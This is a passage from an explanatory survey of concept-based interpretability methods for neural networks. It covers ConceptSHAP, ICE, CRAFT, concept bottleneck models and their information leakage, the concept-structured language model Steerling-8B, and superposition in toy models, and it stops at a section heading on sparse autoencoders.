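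A concept can be essential even if it is useless alone. Suppose a model's output is the exclusive-or of m independent yes-or-no concepts, so it depends on whether an odd number are present. Knowing all but one of the concepts gives no better accuracy than guessing, so their completeness is 0, while the full set has completeness 1. TCAV may miss all of these concepts, because each one raises the output in some cases and lowers it in others.

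To divide the credit between concepts, Yeh and colleagues use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a group's earnings among its members. The ConceptSHAP score of concept cᵢ is

sᵢ = Σ [(m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m!] · [η(S ∪ {cᵢ}) − η(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other concepts. This is the average gain in completeness from adding cᵢ, over all orders in which one could add the concepts. Suppose stripes alone have a completeness of 0.6, grass alone 0.2, and both together 0.7. Stripes add 0.6 if they come first and 0.5 if they come second, so their score is 0.55. Grass adds 0.2 or 0.1 and scores 0.15. The scores sum to 0.7, the completeness of the pair. The Shapley value is the only rule with this property that also gives equal scores to interchangeable concepts, gives zero to a concept that never adds anything, and stays consistent when two completeness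 scores are added together. Its drawback is the cost, since the number of sets doubles with each concept. With 53 concepts there are about 9 × 10¹⁵, so one has to estimate the sum.

Yeh and colleagues also searched for complete sets directly. They adjusted the concept vectors by gradient descent to make the predictions recoverable from them, and added terms that favored vectors close to their nearest image patches and far from one another. To test the method against a known answer, they generated images containing up to 15 shapes, only five of which determined the labels. Participants named the shape shared by the patches nearest to each discovered vector. They identified all five relevant shapes with this method, compared with about 3.9 for principal component analysis (PCA), 3.8 for k-means and 3.0 for a version of ACE. Only eight people judged each method, and the images suited a method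 designed to find what determines the labels.

They also applied the method to text, using ten-word stretches of film reviews instead of image patches. Four concepts had a completeness of 0.97 for a classifier that was 90% accurate at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Phrases near one concept often contained "worst" and "awful", and those near another contained "excellent" and "perfectly". Appending five phrases from the first concept to every review lowered the average predicted score from 0.52 to 0.10, and appending five from the other raised it to 0.68. Because this test changes the input itself, it gives more direct evidence of an effect than a derivative does.

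The completeness score counts correct labels, so a reconstruction could score highly by matching the model's accuracy while making different mistakes. The score also doesn't require the concepts to be understandable, since a large enough set of arbitrary directions would probably preserve most of the information. Yeh and colleagues suggest that if a complete set of concepts makes no sense to people, the model may be relying on something that is hard to explain.

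### ICE and CRAFT: factorising the activations

ACE places each segment in exactly one cluster, so a segment that shows both fur and grass counts as an example of only one of them. It also provides no way to compute a prediction from the explanation, which makes it hard to tell how much information the clustering lost. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) addressed both problems in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (ICE) by replacing the clusters with a matrix factorisation.

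A late convolutional layer produces a list of activations for each position in a picture. ICE stacks the lists from all positions in all pictures of a class into one matrix and applies non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates the matrix as the product of two smaller ones with no negative entries. One holds the concept vectors, and the other holds the amount of each concept at each position. A position can therefore contain several concepts in different amounts, and the amounts of one concept across a picture form a heatmap of where it occurs. Multiplying the two matrices gives approximate activations, which the rest of the network can turn into a prediction.

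Zhang and colleagues could then measure how often the prediction stayed the same. PCA preserved the predictions best, NMF came close, and clustering was clearly worst. They then recruited 157 people to test whether the concepts were understandable. Participants saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose which of five sets of examples it matched, so random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

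| Classifier | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF did significantly better than PCA for all three classifiers, but significantly better than clustering only for Inception-V3. The clustering grouped positions in the layer rather than image segments, so it only approximated ACE. On ImageNet, people who saw PCA's concepts were right much less often than the others but about as confident, so confidence was a poor guide to understanding, as it had been with saliency maps.

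*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) also used NMF, but applied it to random rectangular crops and averaged each crop's activations over all positions. Classifiers often train on crops, so crops are more familiar inputs than segments surrounded by grey. *CRAFT* used the pictures that the model assigned to the class, whether or not the model was right, so that the explanation would include its errors. Fel and colleagues object that ICE treats grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom as different concepts. It is not obvious why it would, since ICE puts the activations from all positions into the same matrix without recording where they came from.

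CRAFT adds three things to the factorisation, the first of which is recursion. Late layers tend to merge the different things that indicate a class, so a concept found there may be a confusing mixture. CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which such a concept is strongest and factorises their activations from an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts.

The second is a new measure of importance. The derivative in TCAV can be noisy in layers far from the output. CRAFT instead multiplies the amount of every concept by a random number between 0 and 1, and records how the class score Y varies. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index, a quantity from the statistics of sensitivity analysis:

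Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | M₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y).

M₋ᵢ stands for the random multipliers of all the other concepts. With these fixed, any remaining variation must come from concept i, including its interactions with the others. When Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance, the class score fell faster if they ranked the concepts by Sobol indices than by TCAV scores.

The third is a map for each concept. CRAFT solves a small optimisation problem to find how much of each concept a new picture contains. Fel and colleagues worked out how the solution changes when the activations change, so existing saliency methods can trace a concept back to the pixels. In one example, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a "shovel". CRAFT's maps highlighted the ground, which matched a concept the researchers called "dirt", and the astronaut's legs, which matched "ski pants". People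 who shovel snow often wear ski pants, which may explain the error.

Fel and colleagues used an existing benchmark to test whether such explanations help people. Participants study a model's predictions along with explanations, then predict what the model will do on new pictures. The utility score is their accuracy divided by that of people who saw no explanations.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
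|---|---|---|---|
| Best saliency method for the task | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

In the first task, participants had to discover a bias in the model. Those given CRAFT's full explanations predicted the model's answers correctly about 94% of the time, compared with 62% for those given no explanations. In the leaves task, CRAFT's advantage over the best saliency method was negligible. In the fox task, where the aim was to understand complicated errors, participants did worse with concept-based explanations than with none. CRAFT therefore seems most useful when the model follows a fairly simple rule that a person can recognise.

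Fel and colleagues tested the recursion separately, on 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people. Participants had to find the one crop in five that came from a different concept of the same class. Experts were right 70% of the time for concepts and 75% for sub-concepts, which was not a statistically significant difference. The others were right 61% and 67% of the time, a difference that was just significant. When asked whether a crop fitted better with the concept or the sub-concept, both groups chose the sub-concept about three-quarters of the time.

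### One problem under different constraints

Clustering, PCA and NMF look like quite different procedures, but Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that they solve the same problem. Let A be the matrix of activations, with one row per crop and one column per unit. The task is to find k concept vectors, the columns of a matrix V, and a matrix of codes U that specifies how much of each concept each crop contains, so that

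A ≈ UVᵀ,

with the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. This is known as dictionary learning, and V is the dictionary. The methods differ in what they allow U and V to be:

- In k-means, which ACE uses, each row of U has a single 1 and is otherwise 0, so each crop gets exactly one concept.
- In PCA, the concept vectors must be perpendicular to each other and have length 1.
- In NMF, which ICE and CRAFT use, neither U nor V may contain negative numbers.
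- In a sparse autoencoder, a neural network computes the codes, and only a few in each row may differ from zero.

A small example shows how much the constraint matters. Suppose we want to find two concepts in a layer with three units, using three crops from pictures of zebras. The first crop shows stripes, the second shows grass, and the third is three-quarters stripes and one-quarter grass. After averaging over positions, the third crop's activations are three-quarters of the first crop's plus a quarter of the second's.

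| Crop | Row of A | Code under k-means | Code under NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | (4, 4, 0) | (1, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Grass | (0, 4, 4) | (0, 1) | (0, 4) |
| Mixture | (3, 4, 1) | (1, 0) | (3, 1) |

Under k-means, two of the crops have to share a cluster. The stripes and the mixture are paired because that gives a total squared error of 1, compared with 9 and 16 for the other two pairings. The concept vectors are the cluster averages, (3.5, 4, 0.5) and (0, 4, 4). The first concept is therefore stripes with a little grass, and the mixture's code has no grass component.

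NMF finds the vectors (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), which correspond to pure stripes and pure grass. The mixture is 3 × (1, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 1) = (3, 4, 1), so the error is zero and the code gives the correct proportions. Because two of the crops are pure, this is the only exact answer, apart from the order and scale of the vectors. If every crop contained some of each, other pairs of non-negative vectors would fit equally well. Fel and colleagues acknowledge in the CRAFT paper that NMF does not guarantee a unique solution, although their results varied little between runs.

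PCA can't return these two vectors because they aren't perpendicular. It usually subtracts the average row first, and the remaining differences all lie along (1, 0, −1). This direction is a single concept, "stripes as opposed to grass", which is positive for some crops and negative for others. The second unit is equally active in every crop, so it disappears from the explanation. Fel and colleagues give the similar example of a dog's head, which PCA might overlook in the class "dog" because every picture has one.

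Each of the three answers is the best available under its own constraint, so the concepts a user sees depend partly on the model and partly on the choice of method. On ResNet50, Fel and colleagues found a relative reconstruction error of 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. When they repeated the extraction on different subsets of the pictures, PCA's concepts changed most and those of k-means changed least. They recommend NMF as a compromise. All three errors are large, however, so much of what the layer encodes was missing from all three dictionaries.

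A good reconstruction of the activations doesn't show that the model uses the concepts. Yeh and colleagues, by contrast, chose concepts for recovering the model's predictions. In the 2023 paper, Fel and colleagues estimated importance in a separate step, and observed that any saliency method can do this if it treats the codes as the input instead of the pixels. For example, the derivative with respect to a code is the directional derivative in TCAV.

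They also proved that four such methods are optimal in the last layer before the output, under the usual tests of removing or adding concepts in order of importance. The class score there is a weighted sum of the activations, so each concept separately contributes its code multiplied by a fixed weight, and all four methods rank the concepts by this contribution. The proof applies to the reconstructed activations, so it doesn't cover anything the dictionary left out.

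Fel and colleagues used importance scores for single pictures to group the pictures by the concept that mattered most. In 90% of the lemon pictures, that concept was the texture of the peel. The network also classified an orange as a lemon because of its peel. When the main concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time.

### Names, segments and small networks

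None of these methods labels the concepts it finds. The labels in the papers, such as "jersey" and "ski pants", are the researchers' interpretations of a few example pictures, and someone else might have written "trousers" instead of "ski pants". The astronaut explanation depends on this choice, because "trousers" would not suggest snow. Fel and colleagues warn that hard-to-label concepts may invite confirmation bias, and suggest that image-captioning models could describe the crops. The methods were meant to free people from choosing concepts in advance, but people's expectations can still influence the result when they label the concepts.

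The pieces also limit what a method can discover. Ghorbani and colleagues note that ACE can find only concepts that exist as groups of pixels, so it cannot find more abstract ones. Crops avoid the grey filling but partly keep this limit, because a concept that depends on the whole scene may not be recognizable in a small part of it.

Most of the experiments used convolutional image classifiers such as ResNet50 and Inception-V3, and ACE, ICE and CRAFT usually explained one class at a time with a few dozen concepts or fewer. Running them on all 1,000 ImageNet classes gives 1,000 separate dictionaries, and nothing ensures that "grass" is the same vector in each. Yeh and colleagues searched across classes and found a grass concept shared by squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, but they used only 50 classes and kept 53 concepts. NMF also requires non-negative activations. Many convolutional networks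 meet this requirement because they replace negative values with zero, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) still assumes non-negative activations when it presents CRAFT. The main layers of language models produce negative values too, so NMF can't be applied to them directly.

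## Concept bottleneck models (2020–2026): predictions made through named concepts

TCAV, ACE and their successors explain a network post hoc, so the network may not have learned the concept a user cares about. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is explainable by design because it first predicts a list of named concepts from the input, and then predicts the label from that list alone. Researchers had used the idea for faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate than those early models. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, including Been Kim of TCAV, revived the idea for deep networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020).

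### The design, and one intervention in numbers

A CBM has two parts. The concept predictor g turns an input x, such as a photograph, into k concept values, and the label predictor f turns those values into a label, so the whole model is f(g(x)). To convert an ordinary network, Koh and colleagues resize one layer to k units and add a penalty for getting the concepts wrong. The training pictures need labels for the concepts as well as the class, but the finished model needs only the picture. They compared three ways of training it:

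- Independent: g learns to predict the concepts from pictures, and f learns to predict the label from the true concepts. The two parts first meet at test time.
- Sequential: g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions.
- Joint: both learn at once, by minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error. A small λ puts the label first.

Suppose f is linear and classifies a bird as a crow or a raven using the concepts "black" and "large". Its scores are 2 × black for the crow and 2 × black + 3 × large − 1.5 for the raven. For one photograph, g outputs 0.9 for "black" and 0.2 for "large". The crow scores 1.8 and the raven scores 1.8 + 0.6 − 1.5 = 0.9. A softmax converts these scores to a 71% probability of a crow. A birdwatcher who can see that the bird is large replaces 0.2 with 1. The raven's score rises to 3.3, the crow's stays at 1.8, and the model now gives an 82% probability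 of a raven.

Koh and colleagues call this an intervention. It changes the concept values the model uses to make its prediction, not the world. If swelling often accompanies arthritis, setting the value for swelling to "absent" may lower the model's estimate of the disease, even though reducing the swelling in a patient's knee would not cure the disease.

### Knee X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 photographs of birds. For the X-rays, the model graded the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. For the birds, it picked one of 200 species using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels, chosen by majority vote.

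| Model | Knee grade, root mean square error | Bird species, error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck lowered accuracy by between 2 and 7 percentage points on the birds but did not worsen predictions on the X-rays, where the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard network.

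To simulate an expert, they replaced predicted concepts with the true ones. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When they corrected every concept, the independent model improved most because its label predictor had been trained on true concepts. A joint model with a very small λ got slightly worse. The bird models needed corrections to several groups of attributes before they improved much, but the main joint model did not benefit. These results are somewhat optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake.

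In the same paper, post hoc linear probes on the standard bird network got 9% of the concepts wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. Even an accurate probe doesn't tell the user how to change the activations to alter one concept and nothing else. TCAV estimates the effect of a small step in a concept's direction, whereas the user of a CBM can set the concept to any value and read off the new prediction.

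Concepts can also protect a model from misleading cues. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, and swapped the backgrounds at test time. The standard network misclassified 63% of the test images, and the joint CBM misclassified 48%. They expected the benefit to depend on the concepts and on the kind of change.

### When the concepts are incomplete

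A CBM assumes that once the concepts C are known, the input X reveals nothing more about the label Y. In symbols, I(Y; X | C) = 0, where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The X-ray task comes close to meeting this assumption because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade, but few other tasks have such a list.

If the assumption fails and the bottleneck is strict, the model loses accuracy. An independent CBM trained on the birds with only 22 concepts identified the species 47.6% of the time (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*).

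The missing information may instead reach f through the concept values. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs whose only concepts are "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so knowing whether each concept is present can't separate them. But the concept values are usually probabilities. If g outputs 0.95 for fur and 0.90 for tail when it sees a cat, and the reverse when it sees a dog, then f can compute 20 × (fur − tail) and get +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The concept predictions look correct, but the small difference between them encodes the class. If an expert confirms both concepts by setting them to 1, the score becomes 0 and the model can no longer tell the animals apart.

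Leakage occurs when a predicted concept carries more information about the label, or about another concept, than the true concept does.

### The experiments that exposed leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, retrained the X-ray models with a single concept each. A model that used only that concept could do no better than a predictor given the concept's true value. For one of the ten concepts, this predictor had an error of 0.80, while the joint CBM had an error of 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 it reached with all ten. The single number in the joint model's bottleneck was evidently close to an estimate of the grade itself. The independent and sequential models had errors of 0.79 and 0.75 and so behaved much more as intended, which led Margeloiu and colleagues to blame joint training.

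They also drew saliency maps for individual concepts and found that the one for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. This is weak evidence because saliency maps have known problems, and they suspected the maps themselves were at fault. Masking part of the image is a more direct test. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes a study in which CBMs still predicted concepts after the researchers had masked the relevant parts of the image.

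Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that sequential training also leaks information. Their model classified handwritten digits as odd or even using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so the true answer to both was always "no" and the concepts were useless. A label predictor should have been right 50% of the time, but it reached 69%. The concept predictor was trained without the odd-or-even labels, so it could not have learned to encode them. But its probabilities depend on how far each picture lies from the boundary of "4" or "5", and this distance alone carries a good deal of information about what the picture looks like. Even concepts defined by random boundaries leaked information, and using more of them increased the leakage.

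In a second experiment, the label was whether at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true. A network given the true values of only two concepts reached an AUC of 0.875, where AUC is the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one. A joint CBM with units for the same two concepts reached 0.999. When Mahinpei and colleagues added a spare unit for the missing concept, the unit did not reliably learn it.

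A concept's usefulness to the model therefore doesn't show that the concept is correlated with the label in the data. The predicted probability of "increased tremors" may help the model diagnose Parkinson's disease even if tremors and the disease aren't correlated among the patients.

### Hard concepts and side channels

The obvious fix is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it on, which removes the small differences that carry the leaked information. Havasi and colleagues call a model that does this a hard CBM and one that passes on probabilities a soft CBM. Mahinpei and colleagues had warned that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts can capture a surprising amount of the data. Sinha and Zhang cite them as finding that hard concepts leak more than soft ones, but Mahinpei and colleagues don't claim this, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes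 leakage with binary values as weaker.

Havasi and colleagues looked for the reasons why hard models are less accurate. One is that a CBM usually predicts each concept separately. Suppose a blurred picture shows either fur or scales, with equal probability. A hard model that draws the two independently will give the animal both in a quarter of cases and neither in another quarter. Their autoregressive version predicts the concepts in order and takes the earlier answers into account, so after "fur" it can rule out "scales". These are their results for the birds:

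| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The middle column is strict because it requires all 112 concepts to be right. A model that got each concept right 97% of the time, independently, would meet that standard in only about 3% of pictures. Still, a model that identifies 82% of the birds but almost never describes one correctly isn't identifying them from its descriptions. When Havasi and colleagues supplied the true concepts, the soft sequential and joint models got worse, while the hard ones improved. On a set of hospital records, the autoregressive model took about six times as long per training pass as the plain hard model.

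The other reason is missing concepts. To cover whatever the named concepts leave out, they added a side channel of extra binary units without labels. Koh and colleagues had worried that a side channel would make interventions ineffective, because the model could encode a concept there instead. Interventions still worked in these experiments, though less well on the bird data when the model had only one or two groups of named attributes. The user can also switch the channel off and get a prediction from the named concepts alone. Comparing the two predictions gives an estimate of completeness, I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X), the share of the available information that the concepts hold.

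A side channel shows the user how much information the concepts miss, but doesn't make that information understandable. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), however, regard unconstrained side channels as a source of leakage and propose three ways to limit it. According to Sinha and Zhang, *GlanceNets* (2022) separates the factors that generate an image before aligning some of them with concepts, and rejects inputs unlike the training data.

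### Concept embedding models, and a defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, wanted to recover the lost accuracy while keeping the interventions. Their model computes two vectors from the picture for each concept, c⁺ for when the concept is present and c⁻ for when it is absent. The label predictor receives the mixture p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻, where p is the predicted probability of the concept. If the model gives "black wings" a probability of 0.1 but an expert knows that the wings are black, the expert can set p to 1, which replaces 0.1 c⁺ + 0.9 c⁻ with c⁺. They make such corrections at random during training so that the label predictor learns to respond to them. They report accuracy equal to or higher than that of standard networks, and interventions that help more than in ordinary CBMs.

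Both vectors depend on the picture, so c⁺ can carry much more information than the fact that the wings are black, and the extra information remains after an intervention. This probably explains why the model is accurate, but it is also the main objection to the model. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that these models may be less interpretable than plain CBMs because they tend to amplify leakage. In a single training run, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage about the label at 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.052 for a plain CBM.

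Espinosa Zarlenga, who co-invented concept embedding models, now defends some leakage as benign. He argues that concepts are nearly always incomplete in practice, so a model without leakage will be too inaccurate to use. He calls leakage benign if it supplies what the concepts lack and if each concept's part of the representation is separate from the rest, so that an intervention changes only that part. To encourage this, he adds a penalty for predicting the wrong label after all the concepts are set to their true values.

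He tested it on the bird task with 22 concepts, using a model with another 500 unlabelled units. This model was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for the strict model, and the two detected the concepts almost equally well. He also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, compared with 4.5 for two runs of the strict model and 2.0 for the leaky model without the penalty. He concludes that the leaky model with the penalty is no less interpretable by the usual measures.

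The result on interventions seems solid, and it refutes the claim that leakage necessarily prevents them. The comparison of weights is less convincing because it covers only the five largest, and hundreds of small weights on unnamed units can add up. They presumably do, since the leaky model is right 26 percentage points more often than the strict one. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with incomplete concepts even a strict model can't fully explain its predictions. But a strict model's prediction depends only on the concept values, so they explain it even when it is wrong, though they can't explain the correct label. The choice is therefore between a complete explanation of a poor prediction and a partial explanation of a better one, and which is preferable depends on the use.

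### Bottlenecks without retraining or labels

Plain CBMs also need concept labels for the entire training set, which *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) identifies as a key limitation. A post hoc CBM keeps an existing network and needs only a modest set of examples for each concept. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes the procedure. Computing a CAV for each concept produces a concept bank. The model then measures each picture's activations along every direction in the bank, and a small new classifier predicts the label from these measurements.

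Like the CAVs, the resulting model depends on the example pictures. Unlike TCAV, it makes its predictions from the concepts, and anyone can see how much weight each one has. Where the concepts are insufficient, a common variant also gives the classifier the original activations. This preserves the original network's accuracy but weakens the bottleneck, as a side channel does.

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) belongs to a family of methods that also remove the labelled examples. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) explains that these methods rely on CLIP, a model trained to place pictures and their descriptions close together in one space. If w is the vector for the text "black wings" and f is the vector for a photograph, the length of f times the cosine of the angle between w and f indicates how strongly the concept is present in the photograph. Adding a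 concept then requires only a phrase, which a language model can supply.

This works only for concepts that words can express and that CLIP or a similar model can recognise, a serious restriction in specialised fields. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that label-free models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, so even long lists of phrases leave something out. The concept values are also soft, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that leakage grows with the number of concepts even when the concepts are random. The accuracy of such a model is therefore weak evidence that the phrases describe what it uses.

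Researchers can also discover the concepts first and name them afterwards. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) builds a bottleneck this way and notes that most recent work treats concept discovery as dictionary learning. When a sparse autoencoder supplies the dictionary, its features become the units of the bottleneck, a linear layer predicts the label from them, and a person or a model then names each feature. No one has to guess in advance which concepts matter, but the names are as uncertain as those in ACE and CRAFT.

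Espinosa Zarlenga sees a closer connection between the two lines of research. People who train sparse autoencoders hope that each feature will respond to a single concept, which resembles his condition that each concept should have a separate part of the representation. These researchers assume that the model contains much more than concepts, and they try to find the concepts within it instead of forcing everything through them.

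### Language models

This design is hard to apply to language models because they predict the next piece of text, and no list of concepts could contain everything that matters for that. Researchers had nevertheless proposed concept bottleneck large language models (CB-LLMs) by early 2025, and *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) cites them. In February 2026 the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model it had trained from scratch with concepts built in. It is a diffusion model, which learns by filling in masked words.

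Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes a model that splits its internal representation into about 33,000 known, labeled concepts, about 100,000 concepts that it discovers during training, and a residual for everything else. These feed into the output through a linear step, so the score of each possible next word is exactly the sum of the contributions from the individual concepts and the residual, as in the crow and raven example.

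The company had to make its own collection of concept labels because no existing one was large enough to train a language model. According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, it extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents, merged them into the 33,000 concepts, and trained another model to label over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) with them.

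Guide Labs reports that over 84% of the contribution to the output comes from concepts and that removing the residual has only a small effect on several benchmarks. The model detects the known concepts in new text with an AUC of 96.2%. In tests at smaller sizes, adding the concepts reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. The finished model came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

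These are the company's own figures. The 84% includes the discovered concepts, which outnumber the known ones three to one and had no labels during training, so it doesn't measure how much of the output depends on concepts that someone named in advance. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists some discovered concepts that seem easy to recognise, such as British spelling, spelled-out numbers and the word "you" in six languages. The AUC doesn't rule out leakage, since Espinosa Zarlenga's leaky bird model detected its concepts about as well as the strict one.

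Guide Labs' main argument is about control. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* says that changing two directions at once in an ordinary model may not produce the sum of their separate effects. In Steerling-8B, the effects of two edits on a word's score do add up at the final step, because that step is linear. *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) gives an example in which a prompt leads the model to produce instructions for explosives. The user finds the concepts that contributed to the answer and suppresses them, with no further training.

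This guarantee covers only the step from concepts to words. Everything before that step is an ordinary network, as is the concept predictor in every CBM. A person can see that "bone spurs" raised the grade of an X-ray, but needs a post hoc method to find out what in the image led the model to predict bone spurs. Steerling-8B's concepts were also part of its training from the start, so anyone who already has a good model would have to train a new one to use this approach, which is expensive. Guide Labs released the weights and the code to run the model but not the code to train it, so outsiders can test its concepts but can't easily repeat the training with different ones.

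## The first sparse dictionaries for language models (2022–2023)

A concept bottleneck fixes during training where a model keeps its concepts. In an ordinary network, the obvious place to look for them is the single neuron, which Network Dissection called a unit. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) drew on thousands of hours of studying such neurons, mostly in GoogleNet, which they call InceptionV1. They found that many neurons had a clear meaning, such as a curve at a particular angle, but one responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Images they generated to excite it showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with nothing in common.

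Olah and colleagues call neurons with several meanings polysemantic. These neurons make it hard to explain a network through its connections. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the one connection between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

Olah and colleagues also traced how some neurons come to respond to both cars and dogs. A neuron in a middle layer detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads this car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping a separate car detector. The network had already separated cars from everything else, so the mixing doesn't come from a failure to tell cars and dogs apart. The researchers called this arrangement superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture, so a later layer can usually work out which is present.

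Fong and Vedaldi argued in 2018 that a layer has too few units for all the concepts it needs. Superposition adds a reason why sharing units may do little harm. However, the evidence in 2020 was a few examples from one type of network, and in 2026 some researchers interpreted polysemantic neurons differently.

### Three features in two dimensions

This explanation is hard to test on a real classifier because nobody has a list of what its neurons should represent. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues instead trained very small networks on artificial data. Most of these researchers worked at the AI company Anthropic, which Olah had joined by then.

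Each input x is a list of n numbers called features, which stand for properties such as "contains a floppy ear". A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the n numbers into a shorter list h and then recover them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of offsets that the network learns. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features.

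Suppose there are three features and h has only two dimensions. The network can't make three directions perpendicular to each other, but it can place them 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The product of any two of these vectors is −0.5, so each feature that is present lowers the reading for both of the others by 0.5. This is called interference. If every feature that is present has strength 1, and b is zero, the network computes the following:

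| Features present | h | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only one feature is present, ReLU removes the interference completely. When two are present, each halves the other's reading, and when all three are present, their vectors cancel out. The triangle therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. If each feature is independently present 5% of the time, the triangle's average squared error is about 0.004. Giving two features a dimension each and always guessing the average for the third would produce an error of about 0.048. If each feature is present half of the time, the triangle's error is 0.56, compared with 0.25 for the two separate dimensions.

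The trained networks followed this pattern. When features were dense, the networks represented only the most important ones, one per dimension. When features were sparse, they represented more features than they had dimensions, and five equally important features in two dimensions formed a regular pentagon. Networks without ReLU never represented more features than dimensions, because interference from an extra feature always raised the loss by more than representing that feature lowered it. Elhage and colleagues measure the crowding by the share of a dimension that each feature gets. In the triangle this is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two-thirds.

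The networks tended to overlap features that never occurred together, as in the example of cars and dogs. When two features always occurred together and space was short, the network sometimes merged them into one direction, and the activations alone were then not enough to separate them fully. In another experiment, the networks calculated the absolute values of more features than they had neurons, so superposition can support computation as well as storage.

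These results show that superposition can arise in training and why it would be useful, but not how common it is in large models. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neat geometry is partly specific to their toy networks.

Elhage and colleagues were mainly interested in safety. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they might be able to show that it has no mechanism for, say, deliberate deception. Because of superposition, listing the model's neurons doesn't give them that list. Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to get it: train models without superposition, find the feature directions in an existing model, or combine the two.

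In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), also from Anthropic, report that the first option failed. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons could still be polysemantic. They explain this with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different word. If the neuron responds to one context, the model predicts that context's word perfectly but gives three words equal probability in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two contexts, the model always gives two words equal probability, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives better predictions even without superposition, so finding a polysemantic neuron does not prove that a model uses superposition.

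### The sparse autoencoder

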